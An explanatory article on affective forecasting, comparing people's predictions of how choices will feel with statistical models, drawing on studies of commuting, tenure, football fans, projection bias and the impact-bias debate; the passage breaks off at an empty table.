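# Affective forecasting and model-based prediction in human choice

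## What are the two ways of predicting how a choice will feel?

Affective forecasting is people's prediction of how a future event or choice will make them feel. Psychologists and economists study it because people base many decisions on such predictions, including whom to marry, which career to follow and whether to have an operation. Affect here means felt emotion or mood, which has a valence (pleasant or unpleasant), an intensity and a duration. People can also predict their feelings from other people's reports of how they felt in similar circumstances. A model-based prediction applies an explicit rule to data on many cases. The rule may be just an average, or it may be an equation with dozens of terms.

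### One job offer

The first way to predict how a choice will feel is to imagine the outcome and notice how imagining it feels. Nearly everybody does this. Suppose a woman lives fifteen minutes from work, and another firm offers her a better-paid job an hour away. She can imagine the alarm at six, the motorway in November and the larger sum on her payslip, and notice how each makes her feel. If she feels cheerful overall, she concludes that she would be cheerful in the job.

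It works well up to a point. Wilson and Gilbert report in *Affective Forecasting* (2005) that people are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but much less good at predicting how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. The woman with the job offer hardly needs a forecast to know that she would like more money and dislike more driving. Her decision depends on how much each will matter to her and whether it will still matter after a year, and people tend to get those predictions wrong.

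For the second route she needs data on people whose journeys to work have changed. The economists Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, had such data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that returns to the same people over many years. They used the eight waves between 1985 and 2003 that recorded commuting time. Respondents also rated their satisfaction with life, all things considered, from 0 to 10. Stutzer and Frey fitted an equation that compares each person with herself at other times, so that a gloomy temperament cannot pass for an effect of the journey. With D for the minutes of a one-way commute, the part of the equation that concerns commuting is

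change in life satisfaction = −0.005425 × D + 0.000035 × D²

The estimate for an hour's commute is 0.20 points lower than for no commute. The woman already travels fifteen minutes, which accounts for about 0.07 of that difference, so her predicted drop is about 0.13 points.

Stutzer and Frey deliberately left income and working hours out of the equation. Economic theory holds that people accept a long commute only when higher wages or cheaper housing make up for it, so commuting time should show no relation to satisfaction. The lower satisfaction they found is therefore what remains after the usual compensation. They estimate that a commuter who travels 22 minutes each way, the sample average, would need about 470 euros a month more than such people typically earn to be as satisfied as someone with no commute. The same calculation gives about 580 euros a month for the woman's move from fifteen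 minutes to sixty. Stutzer and Frey ask readers to treat their figure with caution, since the effect of income on reported satisfaction is hard to estimate.

The equation also calls for caution because Stutzer and Frey built it to test a theory about housing and labour markets, not to advise a particular person. It describes an average German commuter of those years. Sorting people into groups can bring a model closer to the individual, but the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. The estimated drop in satisfaction for an hour's commute was 0.25 points in poorer households and 0.13 in richer ones, and even with this large survey Stutzer and Frey could not rule out that the true figures were the same. They did find the negative relation again among people who had changed their job or their home, which is the group the woman would join. Some of those people, though, may have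 taken a distant job because they had lost a nearby one, in which case losing the job would partly explain their lower satisfaction.

### Four meanings of "utility"

Suppose the woman expects to be just as content as she is now. Her forecast then disagrees with the equation, and to judge which is closer to the truth, we first need to know what to measure them against. Economists would say "her utility", but the word has had more than one meaning. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used it to refer to pleasure and pain. Economists later used it for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) set out to restore the older meaning alongside the newer one, and ended up dividing the single term into several.

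Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a choice, and an observer infers it from what people choose or would pay. If the woman would refuse the job for anything less than 400 euros extra a month, that sum measures the decision utility of the longer drive. Predicted utility is her belief about how the drive will feel: dull, perhaps, but bearable with the radio on. Experienced utility is how it does feel, and its smallest unit is the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, such as her temper in a traffic jam at ten past eight. Remembered utility is her verdict afterwards, say on Friday evening, when a friend asks how the week's driving went. (Strictly, Kahneman and colleagues count remembered utility as a retrospective report of experienced utility, but the two diverge so often that it is clearer to give them separate names.)

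The distinctions matter because people can fail to choose what feels best or misremember how it felt. Kahneman and colleagues first illustrate this with an imaginary man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters again. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and no study of his choices would reveal the difference.

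People with normal memories do something similar. In a cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter, without telling them, let the temperature rise to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69 per cent of the volunteers chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one. Of the 21 who had felt the pain ease towards the end, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

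Kahneman and colleagues propose that people judge a past episode by a rough average of its worst moment and its last, and give its length almost no weight. A study of colonoscopy patients in Toronto fits this account. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the patients' later ratings, while the average of peak and final pain had a correlation of 0.67. These episodes were short and uniformly unpleasant, and people underwent them passively. Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative, and it is unclear whether people remember two years in a job the same way. The experiments do establish that remembered and experienced utility can differ in ordinary people, and that people may choose according to what they remember.

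### What a prediction can aim at

Both methods can be used to predict any of three outcomes studied in the research. Momentary affect is how a person feels at the time, which researchers record by asking people at intervals through the day. Remembered affect is what the person later reports having felt. Life satisfaction is the person's overall judgement of how their life is going, usually measured on the 0 to 10 scale of the German survey.

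Momentary affect raises the problem of how to add moments up. Kahneman and colleagues treated this as a mathematical question. Let f(t) be the pleasantness of an episode at time t, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and accept three conditions: adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing; making any moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse; and replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Given some technical assumptions about continuity, they proved that the total utility of episodes must then follow the integral

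∫ v(f(t)) dt

where v is a function that never falls as f rises and equals zero at zero. In words, each moment counts for its pleasantness, suitably rescaled, multiplied by how long it lasts. For the woman with the job offer the result is unflattering to the pay rise. Forty-five extra minutes each way come to about 330 hours over a year of 220 working days, and all of them count, whereas her delight at the salary counts only for the hours in which she feels it.

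The conditions imply that the order of experiences makes no difference, so a miserable year followed by a happy one has the same total as the reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with both this neutrality about time and separability, the assumption that one can value each stretch of experience apart from its neighbours. On separability, Kahneman and colleagues argue that any effect an earlier hour has on a later one should already show in how the later hour feels. This accounts for an afternoon walk that is less enjoyable after a morning of tennis, but it does not help much with someone who cares about the shape of her life as a whole.

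Researchers who measure life satisfaction don't have to do the adding-up, because the respondent does it herself in whatever way she likes. Stutzer and Frey use it as a stand-in for experienced utility, citing evidence that people who report high well-being smile more in company and that their friends and relatives also rate them as happy. But a judgement about one's life is not a feeling, and the woman might curse the motorway every morning and still give her life an 8. If she has forecast her mood on the road and the equation has predicted her life satisfaction, both may be right. To compare the two routes fairly, researchers have to use both to predict the same quantity and then measure it.

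### Where the two research traditions began

The suspicion that people misjudge what will please them is much older than psychology. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a poor man's son who admires the rich and spends his life trying to live like them. He gives up the tranquillity he could always have had, and in old age he discovers that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility". Smith thought this error was useful to everyone else because it keeps people working hard.

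Economists could have studied this question, but they had redefined utility as whatever people's choices reveal, and under that definition a choice cannot be wrong. According to Kahneman and colleagues, two standard arguments for the definition are that feelings cannot be observed or measured, and that rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them anyway. The second argument assumes that people can predict their feelings, and that assumption can be tested.

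In *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), Kahneman and Snell ran small studies in which people predicted how their liking for something would change over a week and then had it every day. The pilot study used ice cream and the main study used plain yogurt, and both also used short pieces of music. People most often predicted that they would come to like the thing less, even in cases where they came to like it more. The changes that individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced. Age does not seem to improve these predictions. In a follow-up, *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), twenty undergraduates and twenty of their parents tried unfamiliar foods and body products for eight days, and the parents predicted no better than their children.

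The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who named affective forecasting, studied events that people care about, such as the end of a romance or being denied tenure. The error they report most often is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

The other tradition began outside the study of feelings. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, a trained judge weighs the information mentally, while the statistical method combines it using a fixed rule. The rule could be very crude. In a study of 1,000 parole cases in Illinois, Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the length of sentence, and counted how many favoured success and how many counted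 against it. In another study, fourteen counsellors interviewed college freshmen for up to an hour each and predicted their grades. An equation using only a test score and the student's rank at school had a smaller average error, even though the counsellors also had both figures.

Meehl concluded that statistical predictions were about equal or superior to clinical ones in all but one of some 16 to 20 studies (conclusion reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). He cautioned that little was known about the judges' skill, and that some equations had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same cases they were used to predict. Later work has mostly agreed with his conclusion. Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 comparisons in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction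 procedures* and found that formal procedures were almost always equal or better.

This finding may not apply to the job offer. Nearly all of Meehl's studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, none of which is a feeling. His judges were also predicting outcomes for strangers, whereas the woman has a lifetime of evidence about her own tastes that no survey contains. Meehl's comparisons don't show whether that evidence makes up for the errors of imagination.

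### Accuracy, value and authority

Researchers could test which method predicts better by asking many people in the woman's position for their forecasts and computing the model's predictions for the same people on the same scale. A year later, they could check which predictions were closer to how the people actually felt.

No result of that kind could settle whether feelings are the right thing to predict. The woman might accept that the job will leave her a little less satisfied and still take it, because she thinks the firm's work is important or because the money would put her children through university. Her choice is a mistake only if pleasant and unpleasant experience is all that makes a life go well, which philosophers call hedonism about well-being. Kahneman and colleagues do not rely on this view. They write that their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment" has already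 made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

Even if the model turned out to be the better forecaster, and she cared only about how she will feel, the decision to accept or refuse the job might still be hers. Kahneman and colleagues face the same question of who should decide when they discuss the amnesic and his toasters. They think their evidence weakens one familiar argument against interfering with people's choices, that people generally know what is good for them. They see a sounder case against interference in the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it, neither of which depends on how well anyone forecasts.

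## How does the mind forecast its own feelings?

When the woman with the job offer imagines driving on the motorway in November, she feels gloomy and concludes that the drive would make her miserable. Gilbert and Wilson call imagining future events prospection, and they describe three steps by which it leads to a forecast. The person uses memories to simulate the event, feels something now in response to the simulation, and takes that feeling as a sign of how the real event will feel.

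The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. People with amnesia tend to have trouble imagining their future as well as recalling their past, which is what we would expect if both draw on the same memories. Imagining something pleasant activates the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that also responds to real rewards, so the simulation seems to produce some feeling. The last step, basing the forecast on that feeling, is harder to confirm, because someone might feel anxious while imagining an operation but base her forecast on a general belief that operations are frightening. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) compared people's predictions about several emotional scenarios with their reactions in virtual reality. It found correlations between the arousal people predicted and their automatic bodily responses to the events, and describes this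 as partial support for Gilbert and Wilson's account. The correlations fit that account, but they don't show that people base their forecasts on what their bodies feel.

### When the simulation misleads

How a person feels when she imagines an event reliably predicts how she will feel when it happens if two conditions hold. The imagined event has to affect her as the real one will, and the other influences on her mood have to be the same at both times.

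The first condition can fail when people base the simulation on memories that are real but atypical. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson asked people who had missed trains to imagine missing another. The participants tended to recall their worst experience of missing a train, and so overestimated how bad the next one would be. The volunteers in Kahneman's cold-water experiment probably underestimated how unpleasant a repeat would be, because they best remembered the slightly warmer end.

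Simulations also leave out details. Someone who imagines an evening at the theatre pictures the stage and the actors, but not the search for a parking space. These details are often mildly pleasant or unpleasant, and they dilute whatever is very good or bad about the event, so a forecast without them is too extreme. People leave out more when the event is further away. Liberman and Trope offered people a choice between an interesting lecture at an inconvenient place and a boring one at a convenient place. People favoured the interesting lecture when it was a year away and the convenient one when it was tomorrow.

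*Prototypical prospection* (2012) proposes that imagined events lack detail because people picture a typical instance of the event, whereas what actually happened constrains their memories of the past. This doesn't quite fit the missed-train example, where people based their forecasts on an extreme case. Perhaps people rely on a single vivid memory if they have one and otherwise imagine a typical case.

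A simulation is also much shorter than the event. The woman can imagine her first morning on the motorway in a few seconds, but she is unlikely to imagine the 150th, when she may have found a good podcast and stopped noticing the lorries. Feelings usually fade, so a forecast based on the opening moments will tend to overstate how strong they will be overall.

The second condition concerns her present circumstances. If she reads the offer after a dreadful meeting with her current boss, some of what she feels when she imagines the new job is relief at the thought of leaving the old one. She may treat the whole feeling as information about the new job.

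### Focalism

Even an accurate simulation can mislead if it is the only thing the person simulates. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) define focalism as thinking too much about one event and too little about whatever else will be happening at the time. To test the idea, they asked 88 students who followed college football to make predictions one or two months before a game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech. The students predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss, both right after the game and on each of the following days. Before predicting, about half of them filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and studying, and then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour.

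The diary made no difference to predictions for the moment the match ended. But the fans who had filled it in expected to think about the result less over the next three days, and expected it to affect their happiness less.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the more moderate forecasts were more accurate. They had 27 Virginia fans make forecasts about two months before another match, which Virginia won, and rate their happiness the day after it. Fans without the diary had predicted that a win would put them 1.43 points above their usual level on a 9-point scale, but they were 0.14 below it. Fans with the diary had predicted a rise of 0.08 and were 0.54 below. The average error was therefore 0.62 points with the diary and 1.57 without it, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The diary group also happened to start out happier, at 7.46 against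 6.71, which left them less room on the scale to predict a rise.

A separate survey gives some indirect support. In the autumn of 1997, Wilson and colleagues asked 263 fans at the two universities to rate their happiness on Mondays and Tuesdays, and found no sign that they were happier after a win than after a loss. Some of the students also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the match. It is fairly safe to say that the diary makes forecasts less extreme and that forecasts made without it were too extreme, but the direct evidence that it makes individuals more accurate comes from those 27 people.

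The diary might work because people realise that other activities will distract them from the event, or because they expect the feelings from those activities to cancel out the feelings from the event. To distinguish these explanations, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students how they would feel after an imaginary accident that killed a crew of astronauts. One version of the diary listed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, while another listed only neutral ones such as cooking, which evoke little feeling that could cancel out feelings about the accident. Both versions moderated the forecasts about equally, which favours the distraction explanation.

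This remedy does not always work. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin report in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) that healthy people already rated seriously ill patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, and that various similar exercises made them rate it lower still. Their estimates sometimes improved when they thought about how people adapt. Dialysis patients have to plan their other activities around treatment, whereas other activities soon distract people from a football result.

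### Immune neglect

People recover from bad news partly by reinterpreting it. After a break-up, for example, they gradually come to see their former partner as less suitable. Wilson and Gilbert call these defences the psychological immune system and think it works best when people are unaware of it. Immune neglect is people's failure to allow for this system when predicting their feelings.

To isolate immune neglect, the failure to anticipate that we will explain away bad news, an experimenter has to keep the news the same and vary only how easily people can explain it away. Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues did this by having participants fail to get a desirable job. Some were rejected by a single capricious interviewer, whom they could easily dismiss as unreasonable. Others were rejected by a whole team, and it is harder to believe that several people were all being unreasonable. Ten minutes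 later, participants were less upset if the single interviewer had rejected them, a difference they had not predicted. Focalism is a poor explanation of the result, since participants in both conditions had the same other things to think about.

People also overestimate their joy, which defences against bad news cannot explain. Focalism can explain it, and another process that Wilson and Gilbert describe may also contribute. In their account, people make sense of good events too, and an event that makes sense soon becomes ordinary. In a library, researchers handed students a card with a dollar coin attached. Some cards made the gift easy to explain, and others left it puzzling. Minutes later, the students with the puzzling card were in a better mood, although people who only imagined getting the cards predicted the opposite.

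Immune neglect can also lead people to prefer reversible choices when they would be happier with irreversible ones. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with purchases they can't return, because they work harder to see the good in them, yet many will pay extra for the right to return things. The woman might likewise ask her old employer to keep her post open for a year, which would be a sensible precaution but might make her slower to settle into the new job.

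### Hunger, craving and projection bias

These mechanisms mostly lead people to expect stronger or longer feelings than they later have. Hunger, craving and fear can produce the opposite error. People who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how badly they will crave the drug when they have none. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. Someone in a calm or "cold" state cannot fully imagine how strongly they will feel in a "hot" one. People in a hot state also misjudge how they will feel in a cold one, which is why hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next morning.

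Loewenstein and colleagues put the gap into a formula and extended it to other changes of taste. Projection bias, in their sense, is the tendency to exaggerate how far one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, so the prediction lands between the future and the present:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

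The number α ranges from 0, for a person who predicts perfectly, to 1, for a person who assumes that she will always want what she wants now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 points to someone when she is hungry and 2 when she is sated, and that α is 0.4. While hungry, she predicts that the snack will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 after lunch. While sated, she predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 when she is hungry again. The true difference is 8 points, but she predicts a change of only 4.8 in each direction.

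Read and van Leeuwen, in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), tested the effect of present hunger with office workers, who chose between healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as Mars Bars. The workers would receive the snack a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or straight after lunch. The researchers also approached them at one of those two times to make the choice. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

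| | Will be hungry | Will be sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, since the figures on the left are higher than those on the right. But their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices, though it should have been irrelevant to a snack a week away.

Loewenstein and colleagues treat choices in the two matching conditions, hungry-hungry and sated-sated, as people's true preferences. On the crude assumption that percentages can stand in for utilities, the formula gives an α of about 0.31 for hungry workers choosing for a sated moment and about 0.42 for sated workers choosing for a hungry one. The simple formula requires the same α in both directions, which Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge is too restrictive for general use. The matching conditions also may not reveal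 true preferences, since someone who is hungry may order an apple for another hungry afternoon and still want the Mars Bar when the trolley arrives. The study tests the formula only indirectly, because the workers chose snacks without reporting how they expected to feel.

A similar pattern appears in an experiment with coffee mugs that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so both guesses fell between the two real prices. These guesses were about other people, so they don't by themselves show that people misjudge their own future selves in the same way.

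The formula also covers slow changes, such as getting used to a new life. If an hour's commute would feel like −5 to the woman now but −1 once she was used to it, with an α of 0.4 she would predict −2.6. She expects to adapt, but less than she will, so she overestimates the misery. The same bias makes a sated person underestimate future hunger and a healthy person overestimate the unhappiness of illness.

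Noise may be an exception. Loewenstein and colleagues cite studies in which people seemed to expect to get used to noise but became more irritated by it, so they were wrong even about the direction of the change. The formula cannot account for an error of that kind, and it doesn't help the woman decide whether the motorway will be more like a new climate or a noisy neighbour.

Projection bias matters most when people make lasting decisions in a passing mood. A tent that lasts 100 days of use, gives its owner 2 units of pleasure on an average day and costs the equivalent of 250 units is worth 50 units less than its price. On a glorious Saturday, when camping seems worth 4 units a day, a shopper whose projection bias α is 0.4 values each future day at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 units, so the tent seems worth 30 units more than its price. On a wet Saturday she would undervalue it, but she could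 come back and buy it on a better day. Once she has bought the tent and slept in it, it is hard to return. Loewenstein and colleagues show that, on average, this asymmetry leads people to buy too much.

### What reinforcement learning means by "model-based"

A driver who has used the same road for years can dislike it without imagining anything. Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, has a standard way of describing the difference. Model-free evaluation uses a stored value for each action and adjusts it after every experience:

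new value = old value + η × (reward − old value)

where η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the stored value of the motorway starts at 0, each drive feels like −4 because of roadworks, and η is 0.5. After three drives the value has gone from 0 to −2, then −3, then −3.5. Now the roadworks end and the drive would feel like +2. The stored value stays at −3.5 until she next takes that road, and even then it rises only to −0.75.

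Model-based evaluation works out an action's consequences afresh for each choice, using a representation of what leads to what. The value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the woman hears on the radio that the roadworks are over, she might put the chance of a jam at one in ten. The value of the drive becomes 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.4, before she has started the car. This method is flexible, but it takes more thought and depends on the model being right.

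In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson found a way to test whether rats act on knowledge of an action's outcome or on a stored value for the action. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food repellent by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, those with little training pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill. This requires some knowledge that the lever leads to that particular food. Rats with long training tended to carry on pressing, as they would if they relied on a stored value for pressing.

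Prospection is close to model-based reinforcement learning. *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* describes the representations involved, at their simplest, as conditionals of the form "If X, then Y". The woman reasons this way: if she takes the job, she will be on the motorway at seven, and if she is on the motorway at seven, she will be bored. A forecast like hers can be model-based in the reinforcement-learning sense without being model-based in the statistical sense. She has no data set, and her idea of the chance of a jam may come from one bad day. Stutzer and Frey's commuting equation is the reverse case, a statistical model that involves no simulation.

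The two kinds of evaluation can also work together. When the woman imagines sitting in a traffic jam, her stored reactions to earlier jams may well make the imagined one unpleasant.

### Somatic markers

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a bodily version of this idea, called the somatic marker hypothesis. He argued that people learn to associate situations with the bodily states that followed them, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. When a person later considers a similar option, the brain reinstates part of that bodily state, or a representation of it, which marks the option as good or bad, sometimes before she is aware of any reason. Damasio gave a central role to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Patients with damage there may make ruinous decisions even though their intelligence is intact.

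Most of the experimental support comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 in play money on every card, but their losses are so large that players lose a net $250 per ten cards on average. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their losses are smaller, and players gain a net $250 per ten cards on average. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the $100 decks. Bechara and colleagues also measured players' sweating. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a $100 deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such increase. The researchers concluded that bodily signals had guided the healthy players before they consciously knew which decks were bad.

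The main criticism is that Bechara and colleagues measured that knowledge with broad questions about what players knew and felt about the game. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players and asked specific questions about each deck. By the time players were choosing well, they could usually report which decks were better. If so, conscious knowledge could explain their choices, and the sweating might be a result of that knowledge.

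Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that some patients in the original work identified the bad decks and still drew from them, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough. But these patients may have had trouble abandoning a first impression, which would make them fail the standard task even if their bodily feelings were intact. In that task the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to form a liking for them and then give it up. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players.

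## How accurate are people's forecasts of their feelings?

Focalism and immune neglect both imply that people will overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last. Psychologists measure this error by asking people for a forecast, waiting for the event, and then asking how they feel. The early studies found large errors. Some later ones found much smaller errors, partly because they dealt with ordinary days and partly because they asked about feelings differently.

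### The founding studies

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Elizabeth Pinel, Timothy Wilson and two colleagues published six studies of the impact bias in a paper called *Immune Neglect*. They looked at the end of a romance, a tenure decision, an election, unflattering feedback from a personality test, a newspaper story about a child's death and a rejection for a job. (The job study is the one with the capricious interviewer.)

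At American universities, an assistant professor who is denied tenure, a permanent post, usually has to leave. Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would generally be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. They then asked people who had already faced the decision at the same university how happy they were. The assistant professors expected the outcome to greatly affect their happiness for about five years. But among people who had learned their outcome within the past five years, those denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who got it.

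The weakness of this comparison is that the forecasters and the people who reported their happiness were different people. Academics who were still bitter about losing their jobs may have been less likely to fill in a questionnaire from their former university.

Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) used a housing lottery to test students' forecasts. First-year students at an American university were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories for the next three years. They predicted how happy they would be in each one, and expected to be much happier in the desirable dormitories than in the undesirable ones. After the move, students in desirable and undesirable dormitories reported being about equally happy. Because the assignment was random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed much beforehand.

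*Affective forecasting*, a review by the Happier Lives Institute (2022), explains the error by what the students were comparing. The buildings differed much more than the social life in them, so the students based their predictions on the buildings. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, they said that social life mattered more. The woman with the job offer could easily make the same mistake by focusing on how her two jobs differ in pay and distance, and forgetting how much of her happiness depends on friends and family who will be there whichever job she has.

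### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

People can feel terrible whenever they think about an event, even if their everyday moods are much the same as before it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, describe a study by Whalen and colleagues in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after 11 September 2001. Their everyday moods did not differ between the two periods, but when asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

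Levine and colleagues argue that many forecasting studies confuse how people feel about an event with how they feel in general. A typical study asks people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and to predict how happy they will be in general a week later. After the election, the researchers ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. The wording is the same both times, but the forecasters have just imagined the defeat, so they may think they are being asked how they will feel about it. Focalism is a different mistake, because people can make it even when they understand the question.

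To test this, Levine and colleagues used the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, 394 students who preferred one of the candidates imagined that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would be in general a few days later, and the other half predicted how happy they would be about his victory. After the election, the researchers asked half of each group the general question and the other half the specific one. Students who answered the specific question both times predicted their feelings accurately, while those who answered the general question both times overestimated theirs. A study of exam grades showed the same pattern. In further studies, most participants said they had thought the general question was about the event, and clearer wording reduced the error.

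Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that it left out many contradictory studies, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. In some cases, the recoding made a large difference. For studies that asked people how they felt about the event itself, straight after it, Levine and colleagues had found no average overestimate (−0.01 standard deviations). Wilson and Gilbert got 0.50, or 0.35 if they dropped the most contentious studies.

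That average comes from only seven studies, and the two sides disagreed about four of them. In one, shoppers predicted how they would feel about the price of something they bought. Wilson and Gilbert treated paying as a bad event for everybody, while Levine's group pointed out that some shoppers were pleased with the price. The average depends too heavily on such decisions to show whether people overestimate how intense a feeling will be at first.

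In their rejoinder, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, added an experiment about timing. In the 1998 study of the newspaper story, readers had answered a few questions about how well written it was before they reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call that a delay, because the readers would obviously still be thinking about the child. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a similar study. People who had seen only a summary of such an article predicted that reading it would make them feel bad to the extent of 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Three other groups read the whole article and reported their feelings at different points:

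| When readers reported their feelings | How bad they felt |
|---|---|
| Straight after the article | 4.33 |
| After questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| After a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

Even a short distraction evidently affects the feelings people report. Much of the apparent error in the 1998 study may be because forecasters predicted how the story would make them feel, while readers reported how they felt after something else had taken their minds off it. A small overestimate is quite possible even straight after the article. Levine and colleagues found no significant overestimate at that point (p = 0.16), but their p-value includes a correction for comparing several groups, and without it a difference of this size would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

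Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later, which is what the tenure study measured. Part of that error probably comes from people misreading the questions, because clearer wording reduces it. It is still unclear whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while they are thinking about the event. In a grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research, Lench and Levine describe preliminary findings that suggest people predict this intensity far more accurately than how often or how long they will have the feeling.

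So the woman may be right that the motorway will depress her whenever she thinks about it, but she is more likely to be wrong about how often she will think about it.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

Suppose a woman predicts how pleasant three days will be on a scale from 0 to 100. She gives 20 to Monday, when she has a dentist's appointment, 50 to Tuesday, and 80 to Wednesday, when friends are coming to dinner. When the days arrive, she feels 40, 50 and 60. Her relative accuracy, which is how closely her forecasts correlate with her feelings, is perfect, with a correlation of 1. Her absolute accuracy, which is how close each forecast is to the level she experiences, is poor, because her forecasts are 20 points off on two of the three days.

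Someone choosing the better of two evenings needs only relative accuracy. To decide whether a pay rise makes up for extra driving, she needs absolute accuracy, because she has to predict how much better the money will make her feel and how much worse the driving will.

Mathieu and Gosling (2012) meta-analysed earlier studies using both measures. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) summarises the result as showing that people misjudged how happy or unhappy events would make them, but were reasonably good at predicting which events would make them happy or unhappy. This partly explains why one researcher can call people poor forecasters and another can call them good ones. However, if each person makes only one forecast, cheerful people will tend to predict cheerful feelings and then have them. This alone will produce a correlation between predicted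 and actual feelings, even if none of them could tell a good day from a bad one in advance.

Averages can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. The woman's errors about Monday and Wednesday cancel out, so on average she was exactly right. Errors also mostly cancelled out in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020), in which 73 people forecast how much they would enjoy their food over the coming fortnight. They then rated each meal or snack on a phone as they finished it, giving 2,898 ratings. The average forecast was 79.9 out of 100 and the average enjoyment was 80.8. But 30 people had forecast too high and 43 too low, and a person's forecast typically differed from their rating of a given meal by about 16 points.

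Some of that gap was unavoidable, because each person made one prediction for two weeks of eating, and some meals are better than others. Someone who predicted her own average exactly would still have been off by about nine points on a typical meal, according to a rough calculation from the variability that Villinger and colleagues report.

### Forecasts of ordinary days

Most of what people forecast is less dramatic than an election or a tenure decision. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. At the start, participants predicted how they would feel over the week. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to rate how they felt at that moment. Each evening, they rated the day as a whole and predicted how they would feel the next day. At the end, they rated the week as a whole. The scales ran from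 0 to 100 and covered positive feelings, such as peaceful and excited, and negative ones, such as sad and anxious.

The table gives the average error in points. A plus sign means that people forecast more of the feeling than they later reported.

| Forecast | Against ratings at the time | Against ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
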